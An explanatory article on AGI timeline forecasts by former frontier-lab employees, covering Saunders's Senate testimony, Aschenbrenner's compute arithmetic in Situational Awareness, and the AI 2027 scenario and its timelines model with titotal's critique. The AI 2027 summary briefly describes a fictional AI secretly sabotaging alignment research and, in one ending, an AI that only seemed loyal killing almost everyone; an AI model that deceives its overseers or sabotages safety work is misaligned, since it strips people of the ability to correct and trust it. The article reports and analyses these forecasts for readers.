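# AGI forecasts by former employees and whistleblowers of frontier AI labs

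## Who counts as a former insider, and what a timeline claim says

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that matches or exceeds humans at most cognitive or economically valuable work. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and a few other companies are trying to build it, and people in the field call them frontier labs because they train the most capable AI models. Since Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in 2023, a number of people who used to work at these labs or sit on their boards have published forecasts of when AGI will arrive, or have told lawmakers what their old colleagues expect. People usually call such forecasts timelines, and many readers give these ones more weight because they come from former insiders.

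William Saunders is a typical case. He spent three years on OpenAI's technical staff, resigned, and testified before a US Senate subcommittee on 17 September 2024. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), he conceded that "significant gaps" remained but called it "plausible" that someone could build AGI "in as little as three years", or by September 2027. Interpreting this forecast depends on how likely he meant by "plausible", what exactly would exist in 2027 if he is right, and whether he had seen something at OpenAI that was not public.

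### Who is speaking

The hearing was titled "Oversight of AI: Insiders' Perspectives", and TIME magazine described its witnesses as whistleblowers from leading AI companies. Besides Saunders, Hendrix (2024), in *Transcript*, lists Helen Toner of Georgetown University, who sat on OpenAI's governing nonprofit board from 2021 to November 2023; Margaret Mitchell, a former staff research scientist at Google AI; and David Evan Harris, a policy adviser at a Californian group concerned with technology and democracy. A board member oversees executives, budgets and launch decisions, while technical staff work with the models, often including ones the public has not seen. Either may know things the other doesn't, but only the technical staff are likely to know first-hand how fast the research is moving.

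How a person left also matters. Google dismissed Mitchell in 2021, and OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024, shortly before he published a widely read case for AGI by 2027. Dismissed employees may bear a grudge, so their claims call for caution. However, people who resign over a company's direction are self-selected by opinion, which may not be true of those who were dismissed. In both cases, their inside knowledge ends when they leave. Mitchell's ended more than three years before the hearing, and before ChatGPT existed.

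The label can also be applied too broadly, to people who never had an inside view. *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development within a few years, has five named authors, but the press often attributes it to just one of them, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. Most of the main authors had never worked at a frontier lab, as the researcher Neel Nanda pointed out in a comment that opens the post *AI 2027 response followup*.

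"Whistleblower" has a narrower meaning in law than in headlines. A whistleblower uses inside knowledge to disclose wrongdoing or danger at an organisation, but American law protects only some of the people who do this. Saunders attached the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* to his testimony. In it, current and former lab employees complained that ordinary protections "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried them were not yet covered by any law. A timeline claim is even further from what the law covers, because it is not illegal for a company to be close to building AGI.

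The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would be broader. Its text covers former employees, and PolicyRisk's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* mentions reports of security vulnerabilities and of failures to address substantial dangers. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, notes that Congress would still have to add protection for people who go to the public. According to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, the bill was referred to a Senate committee on the day it was introduced and had not moved as of June 2026. Saunders told the senators that for long periods he and hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed OpenAI's access controls and stolen GPT-4, then its best model. That part of his testimony looks like the kind of disclosure the bill is meant to protect, but his sentence about three years does not.

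### What would have to exist

Saunders took his definition of AGI from the charter of OpenAI, his former employer, which defines it as "highly autonomous systems" that do better than people at "most economically valuable work". He explained this to the senators as systems that could act on their own over long periods and do most of the jobs humans can do. The definition is loose because "most" could mean most occupations, most working hours or most of the wage bill. Much valuable work is also physical, so on a literal reading the definition includes robots.

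Other former insiders define AGI differently. *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024) summarises Aschenbrenner's AGI as technology that can automate complex knowledge work at or above the human level, a definition that does not include robots. *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (Toner, 2024) describes AGI as AI that is "roughly as smart as a human", though Toner warns that experts disagree widely about what would count.

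The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, tries to avoid the vagueness by asking what a lab would do with its staff. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), an Automated Coder arrives when a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) arrives when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The most demanding of these milestones is Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A system could qualify as an SAR without matching top experts in other fields, such as law. The length of the gap between SAR and TED-AI is disputed because it depends on how much automated AI research would speed up everything else.

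A forecast's date depends on these distinctions. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote that SAR would likely arrive in 2027 and gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. A newspaper could report either forecast as "AGI in 2027".

Wording alone can shift forecasts even more than that, at least among people who have not thought hard about the question. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by Benjamin Todd for 80,000 Hours, describes a 2023 survey of thousands of published AI researchers. Their median estimate for when AI would do every task better or more cheaply than humans was 2047, but they gave only a 20% chance that it would be possible to automate all occupations by 2079. Todd could not see why the answers differed so much, since occupations are just bundles of tasks.

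Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that in September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the company's leaders and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia openly invoked the arrival of AGI. If they were right by OpenAI's definition, AGI came a year before Saunders's three-year mark. Two months later, Lifland and colleagues were still treating TED-AI as something in the future. These positions are compatible because they use different thresholds, so nobody can score a timeline without knowing which threshold its author had in mind.

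### How the date is put

"Plausible in as little as three years" is about the weakest timeline claim someone can make. It gives the earliest date the speaker takes seriously, but no probability. People who see a 10% or a 60% chance of AGI within three years could both say it honestly.

A probability by a date is much more informative, and forecasters often boil a whole set of such probabilities down to one year. There are two common ways of doing so. The median is the date by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance that AGI has arrived. The mode is the single most likely year. Take a forecaster with these views:

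| Year | Chance that AGI arrives in that year | Chance that it has arrived by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 15% | 15% |
| 2028 | 14% | 29% |
| 2029 | 12% | 41% |
| 2030 | 10% | 51% |
| Later | 49%, spread thinly over many years | |

The mode is 2027, which has the highest probability of any year at 15%. The median is 2030, because the cumulative probability doesn't pass 50% until late that year. This forecaster can truthfully call 2027 the most likely year for AGI while also giving an 85% chance that 2027 will end without it. The mode and median differ whenever the probabilities have a long tail to the right, as they usually do here because AGI cannot arrive earlier than now but could take many decades.

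Mixing up modes and medians has caused confusion. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) explained in a November 2025 note in *AI 2027* that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were somewhat later. When the group published new forecasts around the turn of the year, several newspapers compared the old mode with a new median and reported a delay. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* compares like with like and shows that Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030. That was a real delay, but smaller than the one from 2027 that readers saw.

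Converting one form of timeline claim into another takes guesswork. In 2018 Kokotajlo put a 30% chance on machines reaching parity with human intelligence by 2040. The group's own history of his views converts this to a median of "maybe" 2070. It could hardly be more definite, because a 30% chance by 2040 doesn't determine how the other 70% is spread. Many timelines are also conditional. The November 2026 forecast of SAR in 2027 assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much, so a treaty that halted the labs would not prove the forecast wrong.

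Hedges tend to get lost when forecasts are repeated in public. At the 2024 hearing, Toner reported that many people at the labs thought AGI achievable within 10 or 20 years and that some thought one to three years possible, while Saunders called three years "plausible". TIME quotes Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, presenting only the shortest of these estimates as the forecast: "one to three years has been the latest prediction".

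### What having been inside adds

Suppose the listener has worked out the definition and the probability. What does it add that the speaker used to work at OpenAI?

Lab employees sometimes know private facts that could help them make better forecasts. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, gives some examples in *How useful is the information you get* (2026). OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept the method behind o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, secret for around ten months. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic also knew the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, which describe how best to divide computing power between a bigger model and more data, before Google DeepMind published them.

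A former insider's timeline need not contain inside information, and the best-known ones mostly don't claim to. Aschenbrenner (2024) states at the outset of *Situational Awareness* that everything in it comes from public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field or "SF-gossip". Saunders also used public evidence in his Senate testimony. He cited o1, which OpenAI had announced a few days before the hearing, and its improvement from failing to qualify for an international programming contest to winning a gold medal.

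Former insiders may also have better judgement. Someone who has spent years watching experiments succeed and fail may have a better sense of which obstacles will be overcome, even without a document to prove it. This judgement is hard to check from outside, and easy to credit to the job when it came from somewhere else. Kokotajlo's median was already 2029 in August 2021, before he joined OpenAI in 2022, and by December 2022 it was 2027. His time at the company may account for some of that two-year change, but not for the decades by which his median had shortened before he joined.

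Finally, the speaker may be reporting what colleagues believe. Toner's testimony is almost entirely of this kind, and she told the senators that she did not know how long the world had to prepare. Her report is useful because outsiders cannot easily survey opinion inside a lab, and because hundreds of people could contradict a false report. It is direct evidence of what people in the labs believe, but its value as evidence about AGI depends on how good those people are at forecasting.

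### How much weight to give it

Senator Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, argued for taking the witnesses seriously because they had seen the technology first-hand and did not have "quite the vested interest" of company executives in painting a rosy picture. His point about interest has some force, since an executive who talks up AGI may be raising money on it. It is weaker for former insiders who have since started a fund, a company or a campaign. The witnesses' first-hand knowledge was also of early-2020s technology, so they still had to extrapolate from it, as everyone else did.

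A more cautious view is that insiders' timelines are real but weak evidence, because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to go and work on it. Eli Lifland, now a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, reasoned this way in 2021 and had a median of 2060. By July 2022 he thought he had "badly underestimated" progress on two standard tests, and his median has since moved decades earlier. Discounting for selection was reasonable, but it did not make his forecast accurate. He also attributes a later shift, in mid-2024, partly to spending time with people whose timelines were shorter than his. If that is common, agreement among ten former insiders is much weaker evidence than agreement among ten people who formed their views independently.

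In April 2026 the AI Futures Project argued that such views deserve at least some weight. If nobody at the AI companies thought an Automated Coder possible by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some researchers there expect it must count slightly in its favour. The logic is sound, but the effect can be very small. As an illustration, if the chance of finding a respected researcher with that view is 95% when the Automated Coder is coming by 2029 and 80% when it isn't, finding one should move a listener from 50% to about 54%. In companies with thousands of employees, somebody will nearly always expect it that soon. The share of staff who expect it would be much more informative, but Toner's "many" and "some" are far less precise than a survey.

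In *Is AI progress slowing down?* (2024), the computer scientists Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor argue that private information puts insiders at most a few months ahead, which hardly matters in a three-year forecast, and that whistleblowers who came forward turned out to be relying mostly on the same speculation as everyone else. In a footnote, the three researchers limit this to knowledge about the safety of the models themselves and accept that whistleblowers revealed new things about OpenAI's safety processes. Shlegeris, who is much more worried about AI than they are, similarly guesses that access to one company's secrets would be worth about as much to him as seeing two and a half months into the future. The figure would presumably be higher for someone less well connected, such as a senator. His estimate is for someone who still works at the lab.

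On the question of private facts, the sceptics seem to have had the stronger case in 2024. Saunders's three-year timeline deserved attention mainly because he was competent and had thought it through, and because, by Toner's account, some of his colleagues agreed. It's less clear that this is still true. Shlegeris expects the insiders' lead to grow if AI begins to speed up a lab's own research, because a company that is comfortably ahead has less reason to release its best models. In November 2026 METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. It estimated that the company's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and judged that growth in training computation could not explain the change. The evidence for that judgement was among the passages cut before publication, according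 to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口：超级AI研究员可能明年就来* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site.

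## Leopold Aschenbrenner's case for AGI by 2027

In June 2024, two months after OpenAI dismissed him, Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay arguing that AI could be doing AI researchers' jobs by 2027 and could far surpass humans soon afterwards. Founders, investors and national security officials passed it around. Unlike Saunders, who gave no calculation for his three-year forecast, Aschenbrenner shows the arithmetic behind his date, so readers can check it.

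### His dismissal from OpenAI

Aschenbrenner graduated from Columbia University at 19 and worked for the charitable arm of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, until FTX collapsed in November 2022. The following year he joined OpenAI's Superalignment team, which was looking for ways to control AI systems far smarter than people. In a profile for *Fortune*, Goldman (2025) describes his stay of about a year as controversial. OpenAI fired him in April 2024, and the team dissolved within weeks, after both its leaders left.

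OpenAI and Aschenbrenner disagree about why he was fired. Woo and Palazzolo first reported that OpenAI had fired him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. In Aschenbrenner's account, reported in Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, he wrote a memo calling the company's protection against foreign theft "egregiously insufficient" and sent it to some board members after a major security incident. Human resources gave him a formal warning. Months later, OpenAI objected to a different document, on safety and security preparations, which he had shown to outside researchers. He said that sharing it was normal practice and that he had removed anything sensitive. He also said OpenAI told him that the earlier memo was why it fired him instead of warning him again.

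OpenAI denies this. Its spokeswoman, Liz Bourgeois, said his security concerns "did not lead to his separation", according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). The Independent also quotes her disagreeing with many of his claims. Both sides accept that he showed the document to outsiders, but they disagree on whether it was sensitive and whether the memo counted against him. No public evidence settles either question.

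Aschenbrenner says the supposedly sensitive passage in the disputed document was a line about planning for AGI by 2027–2028. He replied that this was no secret, because OpenAI had already said publicly that it wanted to solve alignment, the problem of making AI do what people intend, within four years. Since he wrote the document himself, the line shows that he held roughly this view while at OpenAI, but not that the company shared it.

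### Counting orders of magnitude

Aschenbrenner measures progress in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. A hundredfold increase is 2 OOMs, and a threefold increase is about half an OOM. The unit is convenient because factors can be multiplied by adding their OOMs.

Aschenbrenner starts with the computation used to train models. Drawing on estimates by the research group Epoch AI, he says that training GPT-4 took 3,000 to 10,000 times as much raw computation as training GPT-2 four years earlier. Part of that increase was a one-off, because GPT-2 was a small experiment and OpenAI used a whole data centre for GPT-3. Over about 15 years, training computation has grown by half an order of magnitude (roughly threefold) a year, and he expects that trend to continue.

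Aschenbrenner next considers algorithms. A better training method reaches the same performance with less computation, so he counts the savings as extra computing power and calls the combined total "effective compute". In image recognition, the computation needed for a given score fell by about half an OOM a year between 2012 and 2021. Epoch AI found a similar rate for language models, with wider error bars.

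| OOMs of effective compute | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | Four years at the trend rate | Aschenbrenner's projection to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | 3.5–4 | 2 | 2 "very likely", 3 "plausible" |
| Algorithms | 1–2 | 2 | 1–3, best guess 2 |
| Total | 4.5–6 | 4 | 3–6, best guess about 5 |

The trend rates add up to 1 OOM a year, so four years give 4 OOMs, a factor of 10,000. That is less than the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which was at least 4.5 OOMs. Aschenbrenner's best guess is higher, at about 5 OOMs or a factor of 100,000, and on that basis he predicts another jump of the same size. Combined with his best guess for algorithms, the increase in computation he considers very likely gives only 4 OOMs. Reaching 5 requires the larger build-out, with a single cluster of computers costing $100 billion or more, and elsewhere in the essay he dates such a cluster to about 2028.

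The dates slightly favor Aschenbrenner's forecast. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so his "four years" to the end of 2027 are nearly five, which would yield almost 5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) at the trend rate. But he is then comparing a five-year period with the four years between GPT-2 and GPT-4. This doesn't defeat his argument, because at 1 OOM a year a shortfall of one OOM would delay the jump by only about a year, but it leaves no room for delay if the jump is to happen by the end of 2027.

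He also acknowledges that the labs are running out of text, which threatens the trend. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on more than 15 trillion tokens (fragments of words), while Common Crawl, a huge public copy of the web, contains only about 30 trillion after a simple clean-up. Repeating the same text helps for a while, but the benefit nearly disappears after about 16 passes. Aschenbrenner guesses that labs will solve this by having models practise on problems, much as the Go program AlphaGo improved by playing against itself, but he still sees "a very real chance things stall out".

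### Unhobbling

Aschenbrenner calls the third source of progress "unhobbling", which means removing handicaps that stop a model from using abilities it already has. For example, asking a model to work through a maths problem step by step can help as much as a tenfold increase in effective compute. METR, an evaluation organisation, tested models on independent work and found that the original GPT-4, without further training, completed 5% of the tests. The version OpenAI released completed 20%, and better training and tools later raised that to nearly 40%.

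Models in 2024 still had many handicaps. They had no long-term memory, could barely use a computer and knew nothing about the company they were helping. They also couldn't think for long. Aschenbrenner assumes that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute. At that rate, the few hundred tokens that GPT-4 could use coherently equal a few minutes of thought, and millions of tokens would equal months.

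Aschenbrenner roughly estimates the benefit of extra thinking time using a result from the board game Hex. A researcher found that increasing thinking time by about 1.2 orders of magnitude (OOMs) could substitute for 1 OOM of extra training. If something similar held for language models, 4 OOMs more thinking would be worth about 3 OOMs of training, or roughly the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Whether it does hold is very uncertain, since Hex has fixed rules and a clear winner.

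Aschenbrenner leaves all these gains out of his total because he cannot put them on the same scale. He expects them to turn a chatbot into a "drop-in remote worker" that could join a company, learn how it works and spend weeks finishing a project independently.

### What he predicts for 2027

Aschenbrenner's central claim is that it is "strikingly plausible" that models will be able to do an AI researcher's or engineer's work by 2027. Like Saunders, who also used the word "plausible", he gives no probability for this claim. Elsewhere he writes more boldly that "we are on course for AGI by 2027" and that such systems could automate basically every job that people can do remotely. He is more careful when he discusses probabilities directly, saying that the modal year for AGI should fall later this decade and that people can reasonably disagree about the median.

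The two versions of the claim also differ in scope, since one covers only AI research and the other covers all remote work. Aschenbrenner accepts that robotics could take longer and that regulation could slow the use of AI in medicine and law. His argument depends only on the narrower version, because he expects automated researchers to solve the remaining problems.

Much later in the essay, Aschenbrenner gives a slower schedule than the one in his summary. In 2026 or 2027, AI works almost as well as an engineer but has blind spots, and it speeds up research by 1.5 to 2 times. A year later it can do more than 90% of a researcher's work and speeds up research by at least 3 times. The speed-up reaches 10 times only in 2028 or 2029. On this schedule AI would not fully replace researchers in 2027, so judging his forecast by that year alone tests only the faster schedule.

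### From automated researchers to superintelligence

The second half of Aschenbrenner's argument is that AI will speed up AI research. He expects labs to have tens of millions of AI chips by 2027 and estimates how many artificial researchers they could run. He prices a chip at about $1 an hour, and at OpenAI's 2024 prices a dollar bought around 33,000 tokens. Thirty million chips would therefore produce about a trillion tokens an hour. A person thinking at 100 tokens a minute produces 6,000 an hour, so the chips' output would equal that of nearly 200 million people. He reserves half the chips for experiments, which leaves enough to run about 100 million artificial researchers.

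A leading lab in 2024 had a few hundred researchers. Aschenbrenner assumes that a millionfold increase in research effort from automation would make progress only 10 times as fast. At half an order of magnitude a year, human researchers would need a decade to improve algorithms by five orders of magnitude. By his estimate, automated researchers would do it in about a year, producing another jump like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, but starting from AGI.

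Aschenbrenner considers a shortage of computation for experiments the most important obstacle, because 100 million automated researchers would have to test their ideas on the same machines. He argues that they would waste much less computation by checking code exhaustively before running it, testing ideas on small models and learning to predict which experiments were worth running. He reports that colleagues at AI labs agreed that avoiding bugs and choosing experiments well could cut the computation needed for most projects by a factor of 3 to 10. Their estimate is almost the only support for the tenfold figure that comes from practical experience.

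Aschenbrenner's friend James Bradbury objected that tens of thousands of academics already work on machine learning but contribute little to progress at the frontier, perhaps because they lack computers. If so, adding researchers without adding computers would not help much. Aschenbrenner replies that few of those academics are strong researchers working on language models, and that those few don't know the labs' methods. This is a fair reply about academics, but it doesn't settle how much 100 million well-informed researchers could do with a fixed number of chips.

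Some tasks may also be hard to automate. If AI does 70% of a job, the people doing the other 30% soon become the bottleneck, and Aschenbrenner allows for a delay of a couple of years because of this.

Finally, ideas may get harder to find. Aschenbrenner roughly calculates that algorithms improved about a hundredfold in four years while the research effort at a leading lab grew perhaps tenfold, so each round of progress should be more than enough to produce the next. He attributes all of the improvement to research effort. But on his own trend line, training computation also grew about a hundredfold over the same period, and if computation for experiments grew with it, that may explain much of the improvement. During a rapid takeoff, the number of researchers would grow much faster than computing power. He could still be right to expect acceleration, but this calculation is weak evidence for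 it.

### Where the numbers come from

The main figures are public, as the essay's opening disclaimer suggests. Epoch AI supplied the estimates of computation and of progress in language-model algorithms. Aschenbrenner notes that progress at the frontier is harder to measure because labs do not publish their internal data. His year at OpenAI might have helped him most here, but he gives no private figure. His undisclosed sources supply smaller details, such as rumours about chip orders, a friend's estimate of one model's running costs and the colleagues' guess about wasted computation.

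Aschenbrenner writes that "perhaps a few hundred people" understand what is coming, mainly lab staff and others in San Francisco, and he counts himself among them. Readers have to take this claim to superior judgement on trust unless his argument persuades them independently.

People who know the labs mostly describe the essay as a good summary of what others there already thought. An AI governance expert told Goldman that Aschenbrenner had taken "common wisdom inside frontier AI labs" and packaged it well. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher and former housemate of Aschenbrenner, said it crystallised what many AI researchers had felt. Aschenbrenner had also previewed some of the themes in a talk to OpenAI's staff. The essay is therefore useful evidence of opinion inside the labs in 2024, but it adds less to Toner's testimony about that opinion than an independent forecast of the same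 date would.

Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* reported in June 2024 that, contrary to this view, the wider consensus among experts was that AGI would not develop out of existing language models. It also noted that Aschenbrenner had a stake in the matter, having just founded an investment firm focused on AGI.

### Does the argument hold?

Aschenbrenner compares GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary school child and GPT-4 to a smart high-schooler. He argues that another jump of the same size should therefore produce a model that can outperform people with PhDs.

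This ladder of comparisons is the easiest part of the essay to attack. A preschooler can learn to get dressed, make friends and, eventually, do research, while GPT-2 could do none of that and had no way to teach itself. The comparison holds only for skills that written tests can measure. It is also hard to refute, because Aschenbrenner can attribute any failure to hobbling and insist that the raw intelligence is there.

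Aschenbrenner concedes that comparing AI with human intelligence is "difficult and flawed", but a version of his argument doesn't need the comparison. Suppose someone has no idea how much more effective compute than GPT-4 AGI will take, and gives equal odds to every amount from 0 to 20 OOMs. If labs add 5 OOMs by the end of 2027, that person should give AGI a 25% chance of arriving by then. Aschenbrenner reasons in a similar way when he argues that uncertainty should be spread over OOMs instead of years. Labs are adding OOMs rapidly this decade, but they will have to slow down once a single cluster costs a trillion dollars, because the economy can't support many more tenfold increases in spending. The probability of AGI is therefore concentrated in the years before the slowdown.

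That is a good argument for taking 2027 seriously, but it doesn't show that we are "on course for AGI by 2027". That bolder claim also requires that 5 OOMs will probably be enough. Aschenbrenner's main reason for believing this is the ladder that compares models with children, so the claim depends on whether that comparison is sound.

Another complaint, that "OOMs" are not a real unit because it is unclear what they count, is right about unhobbling but not about computation or algorithmic gains. Anyone with the figures can count the operations in a training run. Algorithmic gains can be measured as the computation saved at equal performance, although the answer depends on which test defines "equal". With unhobbling, the same technique can help a lot on maths problems and little elsewhere, and Epoch AI's survey of such techniques found gains that typically ranged from 5 to 30 times. Aschenbrenner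 keeps unhobbling out of his sum, so the complaint does not undermine the sum. But the sum therefore does not measure the change from chatbot to colleague, which his forecast requires.

The most serious doubt is whether more effective compute will enable models to do a job. Researchers have shown that larger training runs reliably make models better at predicting text, and OpenAI found a similarly smooth improvement on coding problems. But an employee also has to work out what the problem is, keep a project going for months and notice when it has gone wrong. *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, an otherwise sympathetic account in The New Atlantis, objects that Aschenbrenner narrows "general intelligence" to success on tasks such as exams and software problems.

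Aschenbrenner's best evidence against the sceptics is that they have underestimated progress before. When researchers released MATH, a set of competition maths problems, in 2021, GPT-3 solved about 5% of them. Professional forecasters expected modest progress, but the best models reached 50% within a year and over 90% by 2024. This is a good reason not to expect any particular test to stay hard, though a model that does well on a test can't necessarily do a job.

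A better reply is that AI research is closer to a test than most jobs are. Researchers do it entirely on computers, they can often measure the result, and the people building the models know the work well and have strong reasons to automate it first. Aschenbrenner makes all of these points except the one about measurement. They support the narrow claim about researchers but give little support to the claim that AI could do every remote job.

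OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1 three months after the essay appeared. The New Atlantis notes that o1 could produce up to 100,000 tokens, or about two working days of thought on Aschenbrenner's assumption. He had correctly identified limited thinking time as a handicap, though o1's output limit does not show that it could do two days of useful work.

In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark argued in his newsletter, Import AI (2026), that much of what many AI researchers do breaks down into tasks of a few hours, such as cleaning data and launching experiments. He wrote that these tasks now fall within models' time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that AI can complete at a given success rate. Clark's company sells such models, and a person still has to decide which experiments are worth launching, but these tasks make up a lot of the work that Aschenbrenner said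 AI would be able to do. METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up at Anthropic is also similar to the 1.5 to 2 times in Aschenbrenner's slower schedule, although METR's estimate is for how fast the models improve, while his is for how fast research work gets done.

The leap to superintelligence is much harder to check. Aschenbrenner's predicted tenfold acceleration depends on AI doing nearly all of a researcher's job. If people still have to do even a tenth of it, they could become the bottleneck.

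## Daniel Kokotajlo, AI 2027 and the revised forecasts

Daniel Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner both left OpenAI in 2024, and the press has linked both with the year 2027. Kokotajlo's forecast comes with a simulation that anyone can run, and he and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project have revised it several times. They made their predicted dates years later in 2025, then moved them earlier in 2026. They published their reasons, so readers can see how much of each change came from new evidence and how much from correcting mistakes in the model.

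### From "What 2026 Looks Like" to *AI 2027*

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", a blog post that described the next five years of AI year by year. He wrote that programs for predicting text would become chatbots, then learn to write notes to themselves while reasoning, and then act as agents. He also foresaw American controls on chip exports, though he put them in mid-2024 and they came in late 2022. He expected a wave of AI propaganda that did not appear. Nardo (2026) concludes in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that Kokotajlo's technical forecasts held up but his political and cultural ones mostly didn't.

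OpenAI hired Kokotajlo for its policy team a year later. The post had promised a sequel about 2027 and beyond, but according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, he could not speculate freely in public while he worked there. The sequel came out on 3 April 2025 as *AI 2027*, after he left OpenAI and founded the AI Futures Project. Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen worked on all parts of it with him, and Romeo Dean, a Harvard student, forecast computing power and security. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging.

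Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and started again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises and report taking comments from more than 100 people.

### How the scenario reaches superintelligence

AI 2027 follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals. Until the end of 2026, its AI agents mainly get better at programming. By early 2026, they already speed up its software research to 1.5 times the pace humans could manage alone.

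In early 2027 AI comes close to doing all of OpenBrain's coding. The company can then try out ideas sooner, so it builds better AI, which takes over more of the research and speeds it up again. Through this loop, AI passes the human level in mid-2027 and becomes superintelligent by early 2028, meaning it is much better than the best humans at every cognitive task.

Meanwhile China steals OpenBrain's model, so the company can't slow down for long without losing its lead. Staff notice signs that the AI is sabotaging alignment research, and an employee quits and leaks the evidence to the *New York Times*. A committee of officials and executives then votes on whether to slow down. In one ending they keep racing, and in 2030 AI that only seemed loyal kills almost everyone. In the other, they slow down a little, and a few months are enough to make the AI safe. Lifland said in AXRP's *50* (2026),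 a podcast episode about the scenario, that the authors had tried to write a good ending that relied less on luck but could not make the geopolitics realistic.

The 2027 date came at first from Kokotajlo's intuition. When the project began in early 2024, his median for AGI was 2027. He thought AI was already very good at most things except tasks with many steps, and that companies mainly needed to train it for those. By publication his median had moved to 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. The team kept 2027 because it was still the mode and, Alexander admitted, because it "would be annoying to change". He suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario".

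The simulation that the group published with the story therefore did not produce the story's date. Lifland told AXRP that the team made the timelines forecast fairly late and used it mainly to explain its reasoning, since moving the story by a year or two would have taken a lot of rewriting. But Kokotajlo gave the simulation as the main reason his own median moved from 2027 to 2028.

### The original timelines model

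The model forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. This milestone was more demanding than the Automated Coder (AC), which later replaced it. A superhuman coder would give a lab the equivalent of 30 copies of each of its programmers, all as good as its best programmer and working 30 times as fast.

The simpler of the model's two methods used METR's measurements of time horizons. In early 2025 the best AI could complete, with 80% reliability, tasks that take a person about 15 minutes, and the forecasters estimated that this time horizon was doubling every 4.5 months. Lifland set the horizon a superhuman coder would need at ten years, because METR's tasks are easier than real work in several ways. Nikola Jurkovic, who made a parallel forecast, set it at six weeks.

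They also had to choose the shape of the curve. Each put about 40% on steady doubling and about 40% on a "superexponential" curve, on which every doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Assuming a working year of 2,000 hours, these choices give the following waiting times, before counting any help from AI:

| Horizon needed | Doublings from 15 minutes | Wait if doublings stay at 4.5 months | Wait if each doubling takes 10% less time |
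|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| Ten years | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |

Lifland's stricter requirement adds more than two years on the steady curve but only eight months on the accelerating one, so the choice of curve can matter more than the choice of threshold.

The AI 2027 timelines forecast favored its second method, which estimated when AI would match the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering problems, and then added time for other obstacles, such as working with much larger codebases. Both methods assumed that AI would increasingly speed up AI research before the superhuman coder arrived. In Lifland's version of the second method, removing that speed-up moved the median four years later.

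### titotal's critique

In June 2025 titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, published a long examination of the model and its code, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025). titotal argued that the model's structure was "highly questionable" and that the model had very little support from data.

Criticism focused mainly on the accelerating curve. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take 4.5 ÷ 0.1, or 45 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite in under four years, wherever it starts. A Reddit user demonstrated the problem by changing the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The simulation's median date for a superhuman coder moved only to 2035, and its most likely date was still in mid-2026. The forecasters had also treated the 10% figure as certain,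 although it was one of the most influential numbers in the model.

The group's argument for acceleration assumes that a person and an AI both do better the longer they work on a task. The AI starts ahead, but the person improves faster and eventually catches up. If the AI starts *a* points ahead and the person gains *d* more points an hour than the AI, they draw level after *a ÷ d* hours, which is the AI's time horizon. As AI gets better at using extra time, *d* shrinks towards zero and the horizon grows to infinity. In the comments on a later AI Futures Project post, another physicist objected that performance usually levels off with extra time, and that an AI with a ten-year horizon would already outdo a human engineer's whole career. This is a good objection to infinite horizons, but the trend could still steepen for a while before it levels off.

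METR's 11 data points were too few to determine how AI time horizons would grow. In *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, titotal fitted two different accelerating curves to them, each with three adjustable parameters, and both fitted about equally well. One gave an infinite horizon by 2030, and the other gave a horizon of a few months.

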